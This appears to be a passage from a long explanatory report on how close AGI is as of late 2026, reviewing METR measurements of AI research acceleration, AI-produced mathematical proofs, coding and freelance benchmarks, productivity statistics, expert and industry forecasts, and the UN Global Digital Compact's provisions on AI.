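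Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on computing power could slow the trend and that AI's help with AI research could speed it up. There is now some evidence of a speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR investigation at Anthropic, which concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that outsiders can't properly check these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

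METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives narrower but more direct evidence. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned researchers either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and they spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but it concerns a single task with an easily measured result.

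The effect of a speed-up depends on whether it compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even milder compounding would have a strong effect. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Going from 8 hours to a working month would then take 15 months instead of 18, but the formula would give an infinite horizon after 40 months. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the horizon would reach a working month after 21 months and would never become infinite. It isn't yet possible to tell from METR's data which of these two cases is right.

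## What AI has done in mathematics, science and paid work

METR measures time horizons with tasks that people already know how to do. In 2026 AI also solved problems that nobody had solved before, including the most famous problem in mathematics. But the leading model passes only about half the time on a new test of whether AI-written code is good enough to use, and American productivity is growing no faster than usual. Some people cite the proofs as evidence that AGI is close or already here, while others cite the economic figures as evidence that it is far away.

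### Four open problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. Other arrangements do better, but Erdős conjectured that the number never grows much faster than n, meaning that for every fixed ε above zero, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model's proof shows that for some fixed ε above zero, there are ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, as explained in Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science.

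People contributed little to this proof. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. OpenAI also gave several outside mathematicians early access. One of them, Daniel Litt, called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Several experts told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a proof that Erdős was right would have been richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights. The model applied familiar tools where they had not been used before, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that it "did not invent something fundamentally new".

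The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is about waves, which can focus very strongly for a moment, as light does through a lens. Roughly, the conjecture says that extreme focusing can't last, so at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, Yang (2026) reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that OpenAI obtained an AI-generated proof for every dimension on October 18 and a computer-checked version the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Its key step is a newly constructed differential equation, so Bubeck's remark about the May result may not apply to this one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes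 such manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

The same announcement included a result about 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether you can set n variables to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, all hold. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, said that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. A cleverer method could therefore shrink the exponent by a constant factor but no further. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent to a multiple of

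n log log n / √(log n)

which eventually falls below cn however small c is, so the hypothesis is false. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

The algorithm is unlikely to be useful in practice. If the multiple is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for 65,536 variables is still n, no better than trying every possibility. It falls to half of n only at 2^256 variables, a 78-digit number.

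Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. The paper's host site labels it as mainly AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts". But experts could understand the result quickly. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs of the refutation.

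### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but their exact positions look irregular. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the primes to the zeros of a function, the inputs for which it equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that they all lie on the strip's center line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to the value given by a known formula. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that the hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

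In August 2026 an Anthropic employee told an unreleased Claude model to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. In early October an OpenAI model proved that there are no zeros in the outer eighth of the critical strip on either side. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude and released it on November 20. A week before the release, forecasters on one popular site expected a proof in about 2035.

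Alpöge had a large part in the proof. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right comparable situation. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and came up with dozens of steps that amazed him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasizes Alpöge's guidance and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. If AGI had arrived, he argues, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. This is a fair point about the Riemann proof, but not about the unit distance conjecture or Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, where the model found the main idea without such guidance.

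Alpöge did not write a conventional paper. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. This leaves a few ways to go wrong, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled them out within a day:

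- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People had begun to doubt the checkers earlier in the year, after AI models helped find a series of bugs in them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The volunteers used this checker on the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The AI proof is therefore correct, but people don't yet understand it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said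 250,000, which Marcus repeated, but Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke.

### Whether famous proofs show general intelligence

One reason to take the Riemann proof as a sign of AGI is that people chose the problem in advance. AI companies decide which results to announce, so a list of solved problems may contain only the ones that happened to suit AI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and on October 6 published 722 papers on 372 of them, or 9%. Only 63% of the 372 were fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. No human mathematician has ever had a record like this, but it would have been hard to predict which problems the model would solve. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was the challenge people most often named beforehand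 as a warning sign, according to a post Mowshowitz quotes by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI.

Yudkowsky also argues that the methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at AI research. AI's work at the leading AI companies gives this some support. It now writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research, and METR thought this probably explained most of the speed-up it found at Anthropic. The share of code is a weak measure of AI's contribution, since people can still decide what to build and whether it works. But much of AI research has a measurable result, such as how fast a training program runs, so it is one of the fields where methods from mathematics are more likely to work.

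The main objection is that proofs are unusually easy to check. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A proof checker can then easily find the correct one. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the entire Riemann proof in under 28 minutes. A company can also ask a model for 300 marketing plans, but nobody can tell which is best without trying them out. Easy checking also helps in training, because developers can reward a model for every correct proof.

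Checking can't fully explain the results, though, because random attempts at a 60,000-page argument would never succeed. The model must have been choosing most of its steps well. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ordinary computing each, at a cost of roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out huge numbers of agents working in parallel. The results also covered most broad areas of mathematics. The objection is strongest as a reason not to expect the same performance in management, teaching or negotiation, which have no quick and reliable test of success.

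The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that GPT-4's high score on the bar exam revealed very little about whether it could practice law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly also plan a trip, learn a new job and remember last week's meeting, but GPT-5's uneven scores show that we can't assume this about a machine.

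Under the definitions of AGI, a mathematical proof does little to settle whether a model qualifies. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in the exam by Hendrycks and colleagues, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis could not raise its score. Under Legg's rule for minimal AGI, a single failure at an ordinary task would still disqualify a model that proved it. The proofs count for more toward his "full AGI". They also refute the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know, which used to be a common reason for thinking AGI was far off.

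### Code, research and whole projects

Software engineering has some of the advantages of mathematics, since a computer can run a program and test it. But maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, may reject a working change that is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the program. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November.

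By this standard, the leading model's work is unacceptable about half the time. That is a serious weakness if the model works alone, but less serious if someone reviews its work. The score does not show how far the model is from human performance, because maintainers also reject many changes that people write.

Completing a whole project is harder still, because a client wants a finished product and not just a correct piece of one. The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compared the AI's work with what a paid professional had delivered and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old and doesn't describe current models, which have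 much longer time horizons. Hong's more recent finding that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee suggests that a gap remains, but doesn't measure it on the same scale.

Part of the gap may exist because models can't learn on the job. METR's contractors were much slower than the maintainers at fixing software the maintainers knew well. A model that carries over nothing it learned from one project to the next always has the same disadvantage as the contractors. Notes can help, as they did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but workers in a real job must pick up unwritten preferences over months. Robotics matters less to the question, because the definitions by Legg and by Hendrycks and colleagues cover only mental tasks, though OpenAI's definition includes physical jobs as part of economically valuable work.

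AI has sped up some parts of scientific work and not others. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. Yet about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. A biologist, for example, can now produce ideas faster but must still wait just as long for cells to grow. These results fit well with the argument about easy checking.

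The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, which may be far off. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a report on more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, is more optimistic. It found that 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas and that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But OpenAI was surveying users of a product it sells, so the survey by Codreanu and colleagues is better evidence, although Google also sells AI.

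### Whether slow productivity growth shows that AGI is far off

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years and about equal to the average since 1947. If AI could do most paid work, one might expect each hour of human work to produce much more.

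Productivity growth depends on how much employers use AI as well as on what it can do. If AI saves a fifth of the time on a tenth of all work, total hours fall by 2% and output per hour rises by about 2%. A machine that could do every job by itself would have the same effect if employers had so far given it only 2% of their work. It is also impossible to tell from the 2.1% total how much growth came from AI, since productivity was growing before AI was widely used.

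Timing weakens the inference further. The third quarter ended in September, before the October and November proofs, and many of these results came from models that were not for sale. Even if one of those models had been an AGI, it could not have affected the figure.

Earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power for machinery in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had arranged their machines around a central steam engine, and gained the most from electricity only after rebuilding their factories so that each machine could have its own motor.

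Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They call it "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, not because they think it is unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, which can move only as fast as people, organizations and laws change. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect the economic effects to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI is a meaningful milestone, but their argument also undermines a common reason for thinking it is far away. If even a very capable technology takes decades to affect productivity statistics, weak productivity growth is poor evidence that the technology isn't capable.

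Critics reply that electricity is a bad comparison. It needed wires and new buildings, whereas offices can use AI through computers they already have. AI can also help a company reorganize, which electricity could not. The strongest version of AGI would not require reorganization, because a company could assign it work as it would a new employee. On this view, if companies have to rebuild their operations around AI, that is partly because AI can't yet do what a person in the job does, so slow adoption is some evidence that AI lacks some of the needed abilities.

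Looking at places where adoption is easy should make it possible to separate the two explanations. AI companies are the clearest case, since they have the best models, know how to use them and face few outside obstacles. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that AI has a large effect there, although this evidence is hard to check. Freelance work is another case, because a client can buy a finished product without reorganizing anything. In the Remote Labor Index, the obstacle was the quality of the work, not the customer's habits. Repeating that test with the models of late 2026 would be more informative about AGI than another quarter of productivity figures.

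## What experts and company leaders forecast

Forecasts of AGI range from next year to the next century. Two founders of Google DeepMind expect it within about three years, a large panel of experts puts it around 2050, and AI researchers' answers to one survey question gave a date of 2116. Different definitions and questions explain much of this range, but people also interpret the same evidence differently.

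### The main forecasts

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a system that can do the mental tasks we expect of an ordinary person, and developers would have 13 months from the date of his forecast to build one.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, gives a slightly later date for a higher standard. In October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI was two to three years away, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) takes to mean 2028 or perhaps 2029. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. To pass his proposed "Einstein Test", a system trained only on what people knew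 in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. This standard is close to Legg's "full AGI", so the two forecasts are compatible. Minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and full AGI a year or two later.

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher." A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think even superintelligence could arrive that year.

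Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and most of the panel must agree that it exists.

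The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), an April 2026 review from the research organization RAND, gives the medians from that survey and from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts.

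| Who | What event | Date or probability | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Within two to three years | October 2026 |
| Expert panel | AI outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation at limited cost | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens | April–May 2026 |
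| Superforecasters | Same as the expert panel | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus users | AGI by the website's own criteria | Median about 2033 | Early 2026 |
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |

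### Why the dates are so far apart

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts consider 80% likely. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians of separate questions don't combine exactly.

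Legg gives AGI a 65% chance within 13 months, while the panel gives it about 20% within 13 years. Different definitions explain some of this difference. A machine could meet Legg's standard by matching an ordinary person at every mental task, yet fail the panel's because it is worse than the best lawyers and engineers or costs too much to run. But the panel's standard is looser in one respect, since a system may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, while a single failure disqualifies it under Legg's. The definitions alone probably can't explain such a large gap. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organization and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

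The wording of a question can matter as much as the definition. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Yet the researchers' median forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date includes the time needed for economic deployment. But AI Impacts told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. Wording better explains the 69-year gap, perhaps because people think of more obstacles when they picture a whole job. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that people usually quote the earlier date.

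Adamczewski also explains that these dates depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To get a single date, analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: an AGI first exists, perhaps only inside a company; it comes into wide use; and it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Legg's forecast concerns the first stage, while the panel's is closer to the second because it includes requirements on price and commercial availability.

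### The 76% who doubted scaling

Sceptics often cite a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes the AAAI report's finding that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

This result is about a method and includes no date. A respondent could think that scaling will fail and still expect someone to reach AGI by 2030 with a new idea, or think that scaling will succeed, but only after 40 years. Hassabis's forecast shows that the first view is realistic. He expects AGI by about 2029, though 24matins reports that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. The figure therefore doesn't support the title of Salvaggio's article.

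It is also unclear whether the systems of 2026 count as "current approaches". When the AAAI published its report in early 2025, "scaling" often meant training larger models on more text. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes recent progress to that kind of training as well as to reinforcement learning, more computation when models answer, and software that lets them act as agents. All four existed in some form at the time of the survey, but developers have since relied much more heavily on the last three.

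The 76% figure has little bearing on a system like GPT-6 Astra if "current approaches" meant only bigger models and more text. If the phrase meant neural networks in general, today's systems are the result of scaling them, and their success with unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematics is evidence against the majority view. This evidence isn't conclusive, since doubters can still point to the systems' weak long-term learning.

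*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This suggests that worry about rapid progress is now common in the field. But researchers can want a slowdown without expecting AGI soon, so the result doesn't update the 76% figure.

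### Sceptics and financial interests

Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, still maintained in November 2026 that AGI had not arrived, but his record of predicting AI's progress in mathematics is poor. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in the subject, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be slow, a forecast that advances in mathematics don't directly test. They also reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Salvaggio considers the term "AGI" too vague to guide research and thinks policymakers accept industry forecasts too readily.

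Salvaggio also points out that investment in AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI. Legg and Hassabis work for such a company, so they have a reason to give early dates. Selection also affects forecasts, because people who think AGI is impossible rarely choose a career building it. But financial interest doesn't determine what people forecast. Mechanize aims to automate work and would benefit from excitement about AGI, yet Erdil expects a long wait.

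Some insiders have also said things that could hurt their employers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Asking for a way to slow development is less likely to impress investors than warning that a product is dangerously powerful, so the request is good evidence that many insiders are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

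### How much weight to give recent progress

Forecasters who use the same measurements must still decide how much weight to give recent progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts for an "automated coder" more than a year earlier. By their definition, this will have arrived when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and he now thinks an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

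Changes to these two judgments bring the date forward by about two years, assuming the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours (its approximate level that April) and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes log₂(6,000/1.5), or about 12, doublings, which is 66 months at the slower rate. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the faster rate. Kokotajlo's published dates are earlier than this calculation implies because his model also allows AI to speed up its own development.

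In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method, including that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer to forecast from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast.

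The group's November forecast depends heavily on METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and the group calculated that this put AI-driven progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. METR's estimate, which is based on evidence that outsiders can't properly check, moved his expected date by about a year.

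The expert panel has reacted less to recent progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Their average rose only from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026. They answered before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the proofs of autumn 2026, so their views may have changed.

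### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too slow. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found experts more optimistic a year after the survey, but the median expert still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040.

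Experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd reports that the best score reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizons became outdated even faster. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, but GPT-6 Astra reached an estimated 80% horizon of about eight hours in September 2026.

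Company leaders have more often been too optimistic. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeats Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss, along with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five predictions the website had settled by September 2026, only one came true, about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, so its list isn't a fair sample. Amodei's better-known forecast, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, still has a year left.

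Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. That fits the prediction about code reasonably well, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. It doesn't fit a much older failed prediction on the Ledger's list. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later.

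Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and so has an interest in showing that others were too cautious. But Todd also underestimated progress on several tests, for example by giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were more accurate about the economy. They expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been little.

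Accurate short-term forecasts don't show whose date for AGI is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that higher benchmark scores may or may not lead to broader effects on society. Two people can therefore agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

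### What the forecasting methods lack

Sarma and colleagues review four main ways of forecasting AGI: expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolations of measured trends. In the best-known computing model, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have computing power comparable to the human brain's. Her median date for AGI was around 2050. Analysts who have put newer data into such models get dates around 2030.

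All these methods have serious weaknesses. Almost no long-range AGI forecasts have reached their dates, so nobody knows which forecasters are reliable. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models score too close to the maximum. Few independent experts have tested the models that influence policy and investment. Prediction websites need questions they can settle clearly, so they tend to set a lower bar for AGI, which makes their forecast dates earlier.

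Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved toward earlier dates. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the people who answer surveys, bet on markets and build models all follow the same product releases and test results, so one misleading trend could affect all three methods.

The shift is also less clear in surveys than elsewhere. Metaculus's median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI Impacts' median for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey. But *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) had already reported even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040–2050, from a poll whose results first appeared in 2014. That poll asked about machines that can do most human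 professions as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard, so the surveys are only roughly comparable. Still, mid-century has been a common answer among experts for more than a decade. This is some evidence against the charge that experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away, because if they did, their dates would have moved later as time passed.

Given these gaps, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. For example, they write that anyone planning for a late AGI should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, they will reach two working weeks at 50% success in January 2027.

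## The Global Digital Compact

Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for AGI arriving early or late, but the most widely accepted international agreement on AI, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, does not mention AGI. The compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation that the UN General Assembly adopted on September 22, 2024. It covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and AI. Fourteen of its 74 paragraphs are about AI.

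In *Global Digital Compact*, Gill (2024), then the UN's technology envoy, called the AI part the "first truly universal agreement" on how to govern AI. Schoemaker (2026) notes in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the UN's members adopted the Compact by consensus, so the phrase fairly describes who took part. But the Compact doesn't legally bind them. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, not treaties, so countries did not have to ratify the Compact and face no penalty for ignoring it. Each government implements it while "respecting national policies and priorities", and companies can choose whether to endorse it. The Assembly can create UN bodies and give the Secretary-General tasks, so the parts of the Compact that set up institutions are probably the most consequential.

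The Compact applies only to the "non-military domain". This limit is harder to apply to AGI than to most technologies, because a system that can do most mental tasks could do both military and civilian work. A government building AGI for its armed forces could treat the whole project as outside the Compact. *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), published by the online digital policy observatory Digital Watch, reports that negotiators later wrote the same limit into a draft resolution on a UN scientific panel for AI.

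### What governments agreed on AI

Paragraph 3 comes closest to addressing concerns about AGI. In it, governments recognize that emerging technologies are creating new risks for humanity, some "not yet fully known", and that people need to oversee technology. The wording is broad enough to include the risks of AGI, but it also includes those of every other new technology.

Two of the Compact's general principles are also relevant to AGI. In paragraph 8(i), governments promise a responsible approach to new technologies, "with effective human oversight", at every stage from "pre-design" to decommissioning. The 11 stages listed include development, evaluation and testing, so the paragraph covers AI that a company has built but not released, and the first AGI might remain unreleased for some time. In paragraph 8(m), governments want to be able to identify, anticipate, monitor and adapt to new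 technologies, but they did not specify which developments to look out for.

The section on AI begins at paragraph 50, where governments call for a "risk-based approach". This usually means stricter rules for more dangerous systems or uses, but the Compact contains no scale of danger and no rules that depend on one. In paragraph 55, governments commit to four things:

- assessing where AI is heading and promoting scientific understanding of it;
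- making different countries' approaches to governing AI compatible;
- helping countries, especially developing ones, to build, use and govern AI;
- promoting transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

Paragraph 56 sets up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The remaining paragraphs cover technical standards, support for different languages, training, access to computing power, and money to help poorer countries use AI.

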